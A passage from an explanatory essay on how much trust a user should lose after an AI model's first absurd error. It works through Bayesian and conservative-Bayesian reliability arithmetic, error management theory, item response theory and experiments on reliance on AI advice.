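Their other example is much closer to a striking error after a good record. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for certain metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about 1 baby in 250,000. The chance that she had it depended on how often the test wrongly gives a positive result, which it had not yet been known to do. If the false-positive rate was zero, as observed, she certainly had the disorder. If the rate was at the upper limit from the rule of three, the chance was about 2%. Winkler and colleagues combined the record with expert opinion to estimate a false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000, which put the chance at about 5%.

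A user whose assistant makes its first absurd error faces the same problem as Casey's parents. The likelihood ratio depends on how often a sound assistant would make such an error, and the user has never seen one do so. Assuming it never happens makes the error conclusive evidence that the assistant is unsound, while assuming a generous upper limit makes the error look compatible with a sound assistant. Winkler and colleagues argue against choosing either figure for the sake of caution, because a cautious value for one quantity can be a reckless value for another. They would use the best estimate of each.

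A harmless, absurd error can be evidence about rare, disastrous ones, in the way that a near miss is evidence about accidents. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, call the study of near misses a powerful aid to learning how safe a system is before it has had any accidents. But they warn against inferring safety directly from the most popular count of near misses, the number of times a human driver takes over from a self-driving car. Some takeovers happen because the driver was nervous or the ride was uncomfortable, and some dangerous moments go unnoticed. Similarly, the car-wash answer may or may not come from a weakness that would also produce dangerous advice, and we can't tell which from its absurdity.

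### The worst case that the evidence allows

Zhao and colleagues' main contribution is a version of conservative Bayesian inference for self-driving cars. Regulators will have to decide about these cars when few or no deaths have occurred. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior distribution over the failure rate. With so little data, the shape of that distribution largely determines the result, and assessors often choose the shape for mathematical convenience.

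In the new method an assessor states only what they can defend. In the main example this is a confidence $\theta$ that the death rate per mile is no higher than some engineering goal $\epsilon$, and a floor $p_l$ below which no real car could go, because tyres and engines fail too. Countless priors satisfy these two conditions. The method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence, after $k$ deaths in $n$ miles, that the death rate is within a required limit $p$. As long as $p$ is above the goal, that lowest confidence, written $C$, is given in odds form by

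$$\frac{C}{1-C} = \frac{\theta}{1-\theta} \times \left(\frac{x_1}{x_3}\right)^{k} \times \left(\frac{1-x_1}{1-x_3}\right)^{n-k}.$$

Here $x_1$ is a rate that meets the goal and $x_3$ is one that misses it, so the worst prior is a mixture of two types. A very cautious assessor must therefore consider the mixture used in the assistant example, even though it looked like a special assumption there.

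The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same risk, independently of other miles, and that neither the car nor its surroundings change in ways that matter. Zhao and colleagues accept that this is only an approximation, and Popov criticises it because risk varies with driving conditions.

Human drivers in the US caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose a company aims to build cars 100 times safer, and an assessor is 90% confident before road testing that it has succeeded. The assessor then needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million. A widely cited RAND Corporation study, which used no prior knowledge, put the figure at 275 million, which is three divided by the human death rate (the "rule of three").

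A single death changes the worst prior by moving $x_1$ down to the floor, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death in $10^{15}$ miles. Under this prior, good cars practically never kill anyone, so a death is almost conclusive evidence that the car isn't one of them. Their formula would raise the total mileage the first assessor needs for 95% confidence from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. Under a counting model that starts with every death rate equally likely, the total would rise only from about 275 million miles to about 435 million.

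This is probably the strongest mathematical support for heavy loss of trust after one failure, and it comes from people who assess safety for a living. But the result is a guarantee against optimism, not an estimate of how dangerous the cars are, and someone who adopts it as their actual belief will usually be too pessimistic. It also depends heavily on the floor, about which there is little evidence. If the floor were one death in $10^{12}$ miles, the total would be about 920 million miles.

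Zhao and colleagues apply the same approach to cars that have driven 69 million clean miles in one city and are then moved to another. An assessor who is certain that the new city is no more dangerous needs no further testing. One who is 99% sure needs another 19 million clean miles. One who is 80% sure needs about 170 million, more than the first city required, because the strong initial confidence was about the cars in the first city.

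An ordinary user of an assistant has weaker grounds for initial confidence than any of these assessors. Zhao and colleagues expect high initial confidence to come from simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by established methods. They say nobody can yet verify machine-learning components this way. A new chatbot user rarely has anything comparable, so their initial confidence has to come from the chatbot's reputation and their own experience.

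### Can a convenient prior justify anything?

One objection is that this argument makes distrust too easy to defend, because a person who has lost their temper with an assistant can always invent a prior that justifies their distrust. The objection is serious because, by the formula for the first failure, a user who initially expected a failure rate of $m$ could afterward expect anything from $m$, if they were certain of the rate, to 100%, if they thought the system either always works or always fails.

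For instance, suppose a sound assistant fails once in 1,000 uses, a broken one fails nine times in ten, and the user thinks 2% of assistants are broken. The user's trust in the next answer starts at 98% and falls to about 15% after one error.

But someone who holds this prior must also expect the assistant to get nearly everything wrong from now on. Three correct answers in a row would lower the chance that it is broken from 95% to below 2%. It takes 78 correct answers to clear the flawed assistant in the first example, which fails once in 20 uses, but suspecting that flaw lowers trust by only about three percentage points. With types like these, a single error can justify a large loss of trust that ends quickly or a small one that lasts. A large loss that persists through many relevant successes would need a different justification.

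Ortoleva noticed a similar danger in his own model. He shows that unless the weights always pick out a single best theory, the model could describe any pattern of beliefs and would predict nothing. The diagnostic view also predicts nothing if its proponents choose the types after seeing how people reacted. They have to say beforehand which types there are, how common each is and how often each makes the error in question. Data on real systems can contradict those claims.

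The same objection applies to the counting model. Giving a prior belief the weight of 100 imagined uses, with no separate chance that the system is a bad type, is as much an assumption as a 5% chance of a flaw. First errors look unimportant under the counting model because it leaves out the possibility that would make them important. A critic who calls a user biased for departing from that model therefore has to show that real systems vary in the way it requires.

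In Wunderlich's repeated runs of the car-wash question, most models were either always right or never right, so a user who gets the wrong answer once can be fairly sure of getting it again. But this was only one question, and some of the best models then available always failed it, so a model's result on it was a poor sign of its general quality. The diagnostic view justifies losing trust in an assistant as a whole only if a model that fails one task is more likely to fail others. Whether AI systems fail this way is a fact about the systems, and choosing a prior can't settle it.

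## The case that distrust pays even when the belief is too harsh

On the precaution view, someone deciding whether to keep asking an assistant about medicines may need to know only that a wrong answer about a dose would do far more harm than a right one would do good. They don't first have to work out what kind of system the assistant is. The best-developed theory behind this idea comes from evolutionary psychology, where researchers use it to explain why people so often err in the same direction.

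### The smoke detector

A smoke detector can fail by sounding when someone burns toast or by staying silent during a fire. The sensor can't always distinguish the two kinds of smoke, so reducing one kind of failure increases the other. Manufacturers choose a setting that produces many false alarms because a false alarm is a nuisance, while a missed fire can kill. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) point out in *The evolution of error* that such an alarm goes off about as often as it should, even though it may seem too sensitive.

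Suppose a missed fire is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. A fire alarm should then sound whenever the chance of a fire is above 1 in 1,001. In cases right at that threshold, it will give 1,000 false alarms for every real fire.

Error management theory applies the same reasoning to the mind. Martie Haselton and David Buss introduced it in 2000 to explain why men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest. They argued that missing a chance to reproduce was worse for ancestral men than being rejected. Haselton and Nettle (2006) extended the theory to many other biases in *The Paranoid Optimist*. They argue more generally that when one kind of mistake has reliably been more harmful than the other over evolutionary history, natural selection favours leaning towards the less harmful one, even if this means more mistakes in total.

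In one of their examples, an animal sees something long and thin in a place where sticks outnumber snakes nine to one. The animal loses 1 unit of energy if it moves away from a stick and 50 if it stays near a snake. By their calculation, it should move away even if a stick is over five times as likely as a snake to look like that. Because snakes are also rarer, the chance that the animal is facing a snake is then only about 2%.

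Some evidence from perception fits the theory. Haselton and Nettle cite experiments by John Neuhoff in which people judged a sound that was growing louder to be closer than a fading sound at the same distance. A listener with this bias prepares too early for an approaching object, which is usually better than preparing too late.

### The reliance threshold

The same reasoning gives a rule for relying on an AI. Let $b$ be what the user gains from a correct output, $c$ what they lose from a wrong one, and $p$ the probability that the output is wrong. If the user gains and loses nothing by doing without the AI, relying on it is worthwhile when $(1-p)b - pc$ is above zero, which means when

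$$p < \frac{b}{b+c}.$$

If a correct output does as much good as a wrong one does harm, the user should rely on any system that is right more often than not. If a wrong output does 50 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the user should rely on the system only if its error rate is below 1/51, or about 2%.

In the previous section's mixture example, a failure on first use raised the user's expected failure rate from 0.35% to 3.65%. With $c = 50b$, relying on the assistant had an expected gain of about $0.82b$ per use before the failure and has an expected loss of about $0.86b$ after it. The user should stop relying on the assistant, even though their belief matches the ideal observer's exactly and they still expect it to be right more than 96% of the time.

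| Cost of a wrong output, relative to the gain from a correct one | Threshold | Before any failure (0.35%) | After a failure on first use (3.65%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Rely | Rely |
| 10 | 9.1% | Rely | Rely |
| 50 | 2.0% | Rely | Stop |
| 300 | 0.33% | Don't rely | Don't rely |

The same arithmetic limits the precaution view. In this example, the first failure reverses the decision only if the harm from a wrong output is between about 26 and 289 times the benefit of a correct one. Below that range, the user should keep relying on the AI, and above it, they should never have started. High stakes alone can justify never relying on an AI, but stopping after a mistake is justified only if the mistake changes the user's estimate of $p$, $b$ or $c$.

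So the precaution view still needs an account of what the error shows. After the same failure, a user of the counting model would expect a failure rate of 1.33% and, with $c = 50b$, would keep using the assistant. If the failure came after 200 relevant clean uses, both models would give a rate of at most 0.45%, and both users should continue.

An absurd error may also change the user's estimate of $c$. Someone who expected only small slips may learn that the assistant can be wildly wrong. If they now think a wrong output does 300 times as much harm as a correct one does good, they should stop relying on the assistant even if they still put the failure rate at 0.35%. However, absurdity can also make an error less harmful, because people notice it before acting.

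The threshold applies separately to each kind of task. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) gives a rule under which a user delegates a task to an AI only if the AI's "local error", meaning its error on that particular task, is below a cut-off. A more conservative version requires a high estimate of the local error to be below the cut-off. This version makes the user more cautious without changing what they believe about the AI's error. But if the cut-off already reflects how bad an error would be, a user who also inflates the estimate counts the same danger twice.

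### Cautious action without a distorted belief

The user in the table acted on an accurate belief, but a stronger version of the precaution view also defends beliefs that are too harsh, on the grounds that trusting too much is a worse mistake. With $c = 50b$, a user who thinks the failure rate is 10% when it is really 1% stops using the assistant and gives up $0.49b$ per use. A user who thinks it is 1% when it is really 10% keeps using it and loses $4.1b$ per use, over eight times as much.

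McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, object that when one error does more harm than another, this justifies cautious action, not distorted belief. If something is coming towards you and being ready too late is worse than being ready too early, the best approach is to estimate its arrival time as accurately as possible and then get ready early. Someone whose estimate is itself too early does no better.

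The same goes for the user who can't tell whether the failure rate is 1% or 10%. With $c = 50b$, they should stop once they think there is more than about an 11% chance that the rate is 10%. They don't need to be convinced that it is 10%, because the threshold already reflects how much worse the higher rate would be.

A distorted belief can also do harm when the user applies it to other decisions. Suppose the evidence supports a failure rate of 3.65% but the user believes it is 10%. If the loss from a wrong output is 50 times the gain $b$ from a correct one, they should stop using the assistant at either rate, so the exaggeration does no harm. If the loss is only 10 times the gain, they should stop only when the failure rate is above 9.1%. The exaggeration then makes them give up an assistant that would have been worth about $0.6b$ per use.

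McKay and Efferson do allow that if something prevents the brain from forming accurate beliefs, a belief that errs in the less harmful direction may be the best one available. Johnson and colleagues suggest several reasons why selection might have produced such biases instead of accurate beliefs combined with cautious policies. A bias might take less energy, allow faster responses or evolve more easily from what the brain already had. Natural selection might also be unable to reach a better design if the intermediate steps would have reduced survival.

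These are plausible reasons why people might have inherited a bias, but they are a weaker defence of someone who has time to think and can look things up. In *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups*, simulated individuals and small cooperative groups evolved a bias towards the less harmful mistake when one kind did more harm than the other. Large cooperative groups didn't, because they were good at avoiding both kinds. An AI user who can check published tests and other people's experience may be closer to a member of a large group than to a lone animal.

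### Would an inherited tendency apply to machines?

No experiment seems to have tested error management theory directly on trust in automation. Watching people abandon an AI wouldn't be enough, because McKay and Efferson show that the same cautious behaviour can come from believing that a bad outcome is likely, that it would be very harmful, or that one kind of error does more harm than the other. A direct test would give everyone the same record of an AI's performance, vary how much harm its failures do, and pay people for accurate estimates of its failure rate. If the estimates rose with the harm, that would suggest a distorted belief.

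*The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) reports an experiment that separates the effect of present costs from that of an inherited bias, though it was not about machines. Participants in Zurich guessed whether a hidden state was red or blue. They knew that red had a one-in-three chance, and each got a private hint that was right 60% of the time. In some sessions both mistakes cost the same, and in others wrongly guessing blue cost twice as much as wrongly guessing red.

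By Bayes' rule, a red hint raises the chance of red to 43%. That is too low to justify guessing red when the mistakes cost the same, but high enough when wrongly guessing blue costs twice as much, because the threshold is then one in three. Participants guessed red 16.9% of the time with equal costs and 58.8% with unequal costs. In some sessions the researchers also described the payoffs in the red state as rewards and punishments, hoping to trigger an inherited tendency to suspect hidden agents. This had no detectable effect, though the wording may have been too weak. Even so, the experiment shows that a modest difference in present costs can change behaviour a great deal without any evolved bias.

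Two findings about automation suggest that the consequences of an error may affect trust itself. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) found that people partly forgave an automation error if it did no harm. If only luck prevented the harm, the error is as strong evidence about the system's reliability as a harmful one, so an ideal observer would lower their trust just as much. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* cites research in which false alarms typically reduced trust less than misses did. Error management theory would predict both patterns, but people's trust ratings may reflect how much they mind a failure as well as how likely they think it is.

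Other experiments found little caution where the theory might seem to predict it. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants in a simulation had to tell enemy combatants from civilians, and a robot then gave them random advice. According to UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (2024), about two-thirds of participants changed their minds when the robot disagreed with them, though the researchers had told them it could be wrong. This isn't a clear counterexample, because killing a civilian and sparing an attacker are both terrible mistakes, and it is unclear which one a cautious person should try harder to avoid.

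Financial incentives made participants somewhat more cautious, but not nearly cautious enough, in the experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, which the researchers chose because the AI almost always got them wrong. In the version with the most prominent incentives, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. They consulted the AI on an average of 4.53 questions, compared with 5.27 for those with no money at stake. They also declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, but people with the same incentives and no AI declined 41% of the time.

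*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found the opposite pattern in a comparison of the American public with people at the US Military Academy. In the public sample, 45.1% rejected correct AI advice and only 9.0% accepted incorrect advice. The public leaned towards distrust, but this could come from confidence in their own answers as easily as from an inherited fear of costly mistakes.

Theory also gives a reason to doubt that an inherited tendency would make people wary of AI. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) suggests that people evolved ways of judging whether human speakers are reliable, and that AI-generated text may not trigger them. If so, people might inherit too little suspicion of a fluent chatbot. Johnson and colleagues warn more generally that biases suited to ancestral conditions may cause harm in modern ones, where the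 consequences and probabilities are different.

The theory also doesn't explain why people would lose more trust in a machine than in a human after the same mistake, as participants did in the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, since bad advice does the same harm whoever gives it. To explain the difference, proponents would need separate evidence that the mind treats machines as an especially dangerous kind of adviser.

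### When refusing the AI is the costlier mistake

The threshold $b/(b+c)$ assumes that the user can do without the AI and lose nothing. Often they have to use something else that also makes mistakes. Let $h$ be the probability that the alternative fails, with the same gain from success and the same cost of failure. Relying on the AI is then better when

$$(1-p)b - pc > (1-h)b - hc,$$

which simplifies to $p < h$. The stakes drop out. However terrible a failure would be, the user should choose whichever option fails less often.

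Many people don't choose this way. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, asked 143 students to choose between an algorithm with a 70% chance of success and a human expert with a 60% chance. Success paid €4 in every scenario, so choosing the human cost 40 cents on average. For matchmaking, choosing recipes or forecasting the weather, 70.8% chose the algorithm, but only 50.7% did for driving, reading MRI scans or assessing criminal cases.

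So participants were most reluctant to use the better option in scenarios where a real failure would do the most harm. This is the closest existing test of whether higher stakes make people avoid automation, and it suggests that they sometimes do, even when automation is the safer choice. But only the story differed between the groups, the money at stake was the same, and participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. Some may have chosen the human because they wanted a person to be responsible for a serious decision.

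In breast cancer screening, refusing AI can be the more dangerous choice. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, software determined whether one or two radiologists should read a scan and helped them spot cancers. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it. In both groups, it correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

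A hospital that applied the 2% threshold to these figures would reject the AI because AI-supported screening still missed 19.5% of cancers, even though standard screening missed 26.2%. Going back to standard screening would mean about seven more missed cancers for every 100 women with cancer, with no reduction in false alarms.

Now suppose a hospital sees AI-supported screening miss an obvious tumour, and its doctors suspect a flaw that lowers detection to 60%. At that invented rate, the hospital should return to the standard method only if the chance of such a flaw is above about one in three. One miss is unlikely to raise the chance that far, because screening normally misses some cancers with or without AI. In the trial, roughly 80 women in the AI group and 90 in the other group were diagnosed between screenings with a cancer that screening had not detected, a difference that could be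 due to chance.

The trial supports using AI alongside radiologists, not replacing them. A hospital whose patients or scanners differ from those in Sweden would have less reason for confidence, and might reasonably have a second radiologist read more of the scans for a while. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that AI reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%. The hospital would give up some of that saving but keep the AI's help in finding cancers. If it switched the AI off, it would lose that help and stop learning whether its suspicion was right.

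## What an ideal observer would conclude from an error

A hospital deciding whether to switch off its screening software needs an accurate estimate of how often the software will fail. The usual standard for such estimates is the ideal observer, but two ideal observers who start from different assumptions can react very differently to the same error.

### What goes into the benchmark

To call a reaction too strong, researchers first have to determine what the person believed before the error, which hypotheses the person was considering, and how likely the error was under each. They also have to decide whether one error makes another more likely and whether the system can change.

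In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people moved their beliefs about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribed. Participants checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures with the help of a simulated AI. The researchers scripted it to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures. Each task had ten trials, and after each trial participants saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

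To find out how firmly participants held their initial beliefs, the researchers asked them what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong. In the counting model, if a belief has the weight of $n$ imagined trials, the two resulting beliefs differ by $1/(n+1)$. For example, someone who starts at 70% and would move to 73% after a success or 63% after a failure has a gap of 10 percentage points, so $n$ is 9.

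Many participants gave answers that didn't fit the model. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a reanalysis of the data, used an inferred $n$ for 440 of the 720 participant-task combinations and assumed that $n$ was 10 for another 216. It also tried 5 and 20, and the choice can matter. Suppose a participant's trust falls from 70% to 60% after a first failure. The ideal observer's trust would fall to 58% if $n$ is 5, which makes the participant's reaction too weak, but only to 64% if $n$ is 10, which makes it too strong.

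The assumption that outcomes are independent can matter even more. In the picture task, exactly one of the ten answers was wrong, at a random position. A participant who knew this should have been certain after the error that all the remaining answers would be right.

Biswas and colleagues also assumed that a rational user would start afresh with each new task. Their participants instead carried some of their belief over. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a belief 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. But carrying beliefs over is a mistake only if performance on one task doesn't predict performance on another. If an AI that is bad at grammar also tends to be bad at planning trips, an ideal observer would carry over some distrust too.

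### Separating the base rate from the evidence

In 1980 the economist David Grether introduced a generalisation of Bayes' rule that researchers still use to score people's reactions. In logarithms it is

$$\log(\text{posterior odds}) = g \times \log(\text{prior odds}) + d \times \log(\text{likelihood ratio}).$$

For an ideal observer, $g$ and $d$ are both 1. A $g$ below 1 means base-rate neglect, a $d$ above 1 means overreaction to the new evidence, and a $d$ below 1 means underreaction.

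Take the user who saw a 5% chance that the assistant was unreliable and then an error with a likelihood ratio of 10.

| $g$ | $d$ | Belief that the assistant is unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 70% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 42% |

The person in the last row underreacts to the error and still ends up more pessimistic than the ideal observer, because they also give too little weight to the assistant's good reputation. So evidence that people underreact to errors doesn't show that they keep too much trust. A single final belief fits many combinations of $g$ and $d$. To estimate both, researchers need reactions to several problems in which the prior odds and the likelihood ratio vary separately.

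A person's $d$ may vary from error to error. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If they treat AI errors the same way, they lose too much trust after mistakes that reveal little and too little after mistakes that reveal a lot, and an average $d$ close to 1 could hide both biases.

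Grether's equation may also have the wrong form. It implies that evidence of a given strength moves an undecided person by more percentage points than someone who is nearly certain of the opposite. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, 377 people judged from photographs whether someone was over 21 and then received an AI's opinion. They revised their beliefs most when the AI contradicted a nearly certain belief. Two other rules predicted the revisions better than Grether's.

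### Easy questions and hard ones

The equation needs a likelihood ratio, and item response theory gives one way to calculate it. Test designers use this theory to estimate ability from the questions that people get right and wrong. In its simplest version, someone with ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $\delta$ correctly with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}.$$

The probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and it rises as the question gets easier. Suppose a strong assistant has an ability of 2 and a weak one has an ability of 0.

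| Question | Strong assistant fails | Weak assistant fails | Likelihood ratio of a failure (for "weak") | Likelihood ratio of a success (for "strong") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (difficulty −2) | 1.8% | 11.9% | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| Hard (difficulty 3) | 73.1% | 95.3% | 1.3 | 5.7 |

A user who initially sees a 5% chance that their assistant is weak should raise it to about 26% after a failure on the easy question, but only to 6.4% after a failure on the hard one. This is the clearest argument for taking easy-task errors seriously, and it doesn't depend on how vivid the error is. However easy the question, though, the weak assistant can be at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely to fail as the strong one, because their abilities are 2 apart. An easy-task error comes close to proving that the assistant is weak only when the gap in ability is very large.

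The calculation also assumes that human difficulty, the share of people who fail a task, tracks how hard the task is for machines. If a question that people find trivial has a difficulty of 3 for AI systems, the likelihood ratio is 1.3 and failing it is very weak evidence.

Even a small doubt about whether the question is easy for machines greatly lowers the likelihood ratio. If the user is 90% sure that the question is as easy for machines as for people (−2), and sees a 10% chance that it is hard for machines (3), the ratio drops from 6.6 to about 2.3. Strong assistants very rarely fail questions that are easy for them, so when one does fail, the most likely explanation is that the question wasn't easy for it.

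Users often see an assistant fail an easy question and solve a hard one. In this model the two results nearly cancel out, with a combined likelihood ratio of about 1.2 in favour of "weak". But that pair of results has a probability below 0.6% whether the assistant is strong or weak. Someone who keeps seeing such pairs should therefore doubt that one scale of difficulty fits both people and machines, instead of trying to decide whether the assistant is strong or weak.

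### When the user can't check the answer

In these calculations the user knows that the answer was wrong. In practice they may only find it implausible, and must then judge the answer and the assistant at the same time. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model of this problem. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, examine it alongside a rival model by Erik Olsson.

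In the Bovens–Hartmann model a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random, in which case it asserts the claim with probability $a$, usually 0.5. Let $r$ be the user's initial probability that the source is reliable, and $h$ their initial probability that the claim is true. If the source asserts the claim, the two probabilities become

$$P(\text{reliable}) = \frac{hr}{hr+(1-r)a}, \qquad P(\text{true}) = \frac{h\,[r+(1-r)a]}{hr+(1-r)a}.$$

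Suppose a user is 80% sure that the assistant is reliable, and it asserts something the user thought only 10% likely. The user's belief in the claim rises to 50%, and their trust in the assistant falls to 44%. Trust falls whenever $h$ is below $a$, whether or not the claim is true. A user with mistaken opinions will therefore lose trust in an assistant that corrects them, even while following Bayes' rule. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch report experimental support for the model as a description of how people revise their view of a source.

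In this model, a reliable source never errs, so one definitely wrong answer reduces trust to zero. One error need not have that effect in Olsson's model, because it allows every degree of reliability, from always right to always wrong.

Merdes and colleagues tested both models in simulations. Each simulated reasoner received ten reports about a claim from a source whose real accuracy ranged from 0 to 100%. They scored the reasoner's final belief by its squared distance from the truth (the Brier score). Reasoners who revised their trust after each report were hardly more accurate than one who kept it fixed at about two-thirds. The reasoners could check the source only against their own uncertain opinions, so those who began by trusting a consistent liar never discovered that it was lying.

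Comparing a source's answers with known outcomes is far better, and this makes easy tasks especially useful. Someone who asks about tax law may be unable to tell an error from a surprising truth, but nearly everyone who thinks about the car wash for a moment knows that the car has to be there. However, the tasks people can check most easily are often not the ones they need help with.

People who update by Bayes' rule can also move in opposite directions on the same evidence if they initially disagree about how reliable its source is, as Henderson and Gebharter show in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*. So the split between sceptics and defenders over the car-wash answer doesn't prove that either side reasoned badly.

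### When the system may have changed

If an assistant's error rate is fixed, the ideal observer gives an error from last year the same weight as one from this morning. But developers replace the models behind their products, so old results may describe a system that no longer exists. A simple way to allow for this is to multiply the counts of successes and failures by a constant factor before adding each new outcome. With a factor of 0.95, a record of any length carries at most the weight of $1/(1-0.95)$, or 20 uses.

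One more error lowered the estimate of the earlier user, who had seen 190 successes and 10 failures, only from 95% to 94.5%. If a user who discounts in this way also starts at 95% after a long record, their estimate falls to about 90%. It also returns to 95% sooner, after 13 correct answers instead of 19.

The possibility that the assistant has changed justifies reacting more strongly to a new error, but also forgetting it sooner. A user who dismisses months of good results because of an update should dismiss earlier mistakes too. The factor should also match how often the system changes. For someone who asks 20 questions a day, a factor of 0.95 discards most of the evidence within a couple of days, which is much too fast if the developer updates the model every few months.

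### From belief to reliance

Researchers often define appropriate reliance as accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. By that definition, someone who follows an adviser that is right 95% of the time relies on it inappropriately whenever it is wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares people with a rational decision-maker who sees the same information and chooses between the person's own answer and the AI's.

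Suppose a user and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, 50 about dates and 50 about local customs. The AI is right on 45 of the date questions and 15 of the customs questions, and the user is right on the rest. Always following the AI gives 60 correct answers, compared with 40 for always ignoring it. The rational decision-maker follows it on dates only and gets 80.

Suppose a striking error makes the user cut their reliance on the AI to 20 questions, which they pick without regard to topic. They get 44 right on average, but would have got 56 if they had relied on it for 20 questions about dates. They lose 36 correct answers compared with the rational decision-maker. Of these, 24 come from relying on the AI too little, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and 12 from relying on it for the wrong questions, which they call discrimination loss. A second user who follows the AI on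 50 questions at random has the right level of reliance but still gets only 50 right.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In one, people answered questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Participants relied on the AI somewhat too much, but this hurt their performance much less than following it on the wrong questions did. If that is typical, users benefit most from a striking error by learning where the AI fails, and trusting it less in general doesn't help them do that.

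However, the rational decision-maker in this framework already knows how accuracy varies from case to case. The framework therefore measures how far people fall short of what a fully informed person could achieve, not how much they should learn from one mistake. When nearly every case is unique, the main calculation also gives the decision-maker a kind of hindsight, which exaggerates people's losses. Guo and colleagues confirmed their conclusions with a coarser calculation that avoids this problem.

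### Models that describe people

Some models of trust resemble Bayesian benchmarks but only describe how people's trust changes. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, modify the counting model so that each success adds $w_s$ to the count of successes and each failure adds $w_f$ to the count of failures. They estimated both weights for each of 39 people, who had rated their trust in a team of threat-detecting drones after each of 100 trials. The model predicted these ratings better than two earlier models did, and most participants gave failures more weight than successes.

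If the drones are right with probability $r$, trust in this model eventually settles at

$$\frac{r w_s}{r w_s + (1-r) w_f}.$$

In Guo and Yang's example, each success has a weight of 20 and each failure a weight of 50. Trust in a drone that is right 90% of the time then settles at 78%, however much experience the person has with it. It would settle at 90% only if the weights were equal. Guo and Yang call people whose ratings fit their model well "Bayesian" decision-makers, but they mean that these people's trust responds to performance and then stabilises, not that it stabilises at the right level.

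*Learning to Trust* (2026) similarly fits separate learning rates for an AI's correct and incorrect answers. Such models can predict people well because the fitted rates include whatever bias people have, so a good fit isn't evidence that the reaction is rational. Unequal rates don't prove bias here either, because the ratings may partly reflect how much participants minded the failures.

### Almost any reaction fits some prior

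The previous sections gave priors under which a single error justifies a very large loss of trust. Molavi (2021), in *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*, proves a more general result. If a researcher observes people's beliefs before and after they receive some information, but doesn't know what the information was or how they thought it arose, almost any change in those beliefs is consistent with Bayes' rule. The main exception is when someone comes to believe something to which they had given zero probability.

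In Molavi's example, people start out 50% sure of a claim. Afterwards a quarter of them are 80% sure and the rest are certain. Nobody should expect evidence to push them in one direction only, but this pattern is consistent with Bayes' rule if they had all seen a 44% chance of other news that would have refuted the claim, and that news never came. By the same reasoning, users whose trust always falls could say they had been expecting excellent news.

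This is also a practical difficulty with real AI products. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* points out that when people don't know how an AI's recommendations relate to the truth, there is no unique Bayesian benchmark unless the researcher adds assumptions about what those people think the relation is.

### How "biased" becomes testable

Researchers can rule out convenient priors by asking people for their priors in advance, as Biswas and colleagues did. But this tests only whether people are consistent, so someone who correctly predicts their own overreaction will pass. Suppose someone says beforehand that their trust is 90%, and that it would rise to 96% after a correct answer and fall to 40% after a wrong one. In the counting model, their belief has the weight of less than one trial, and if their trust does fall to 40% after a wrong answer, they count as an ideal observer.

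A stricter approach is to tell participants that, say, 5% of the assistants in a study are flawed, and how often flawed and sound assistants fail. Participants then know the prior odds and the likelihood ratio, and Grether's regression can show which of the two they misuse. But this removes the uncertainty on which the diagnostic view depends. Someone who handles stated error rates badly may still have good reasons to be wary of a product whose error rates nobody has published.

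Researchers can score people's forecasts without assuming anything about their priors. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, and a user who has just seen it make an error says it has a 50% chance of being right next time. The user's expected Brier score is 0.25, compared with 0.0475 for someone who says 95% (lower is better). One forecast proves little, but researchers can compare all the forecasts people make just after an error with how often the AI was right on the next task. If people say 60% on average and the AI is right 90% of the time, they have lost too much trust.

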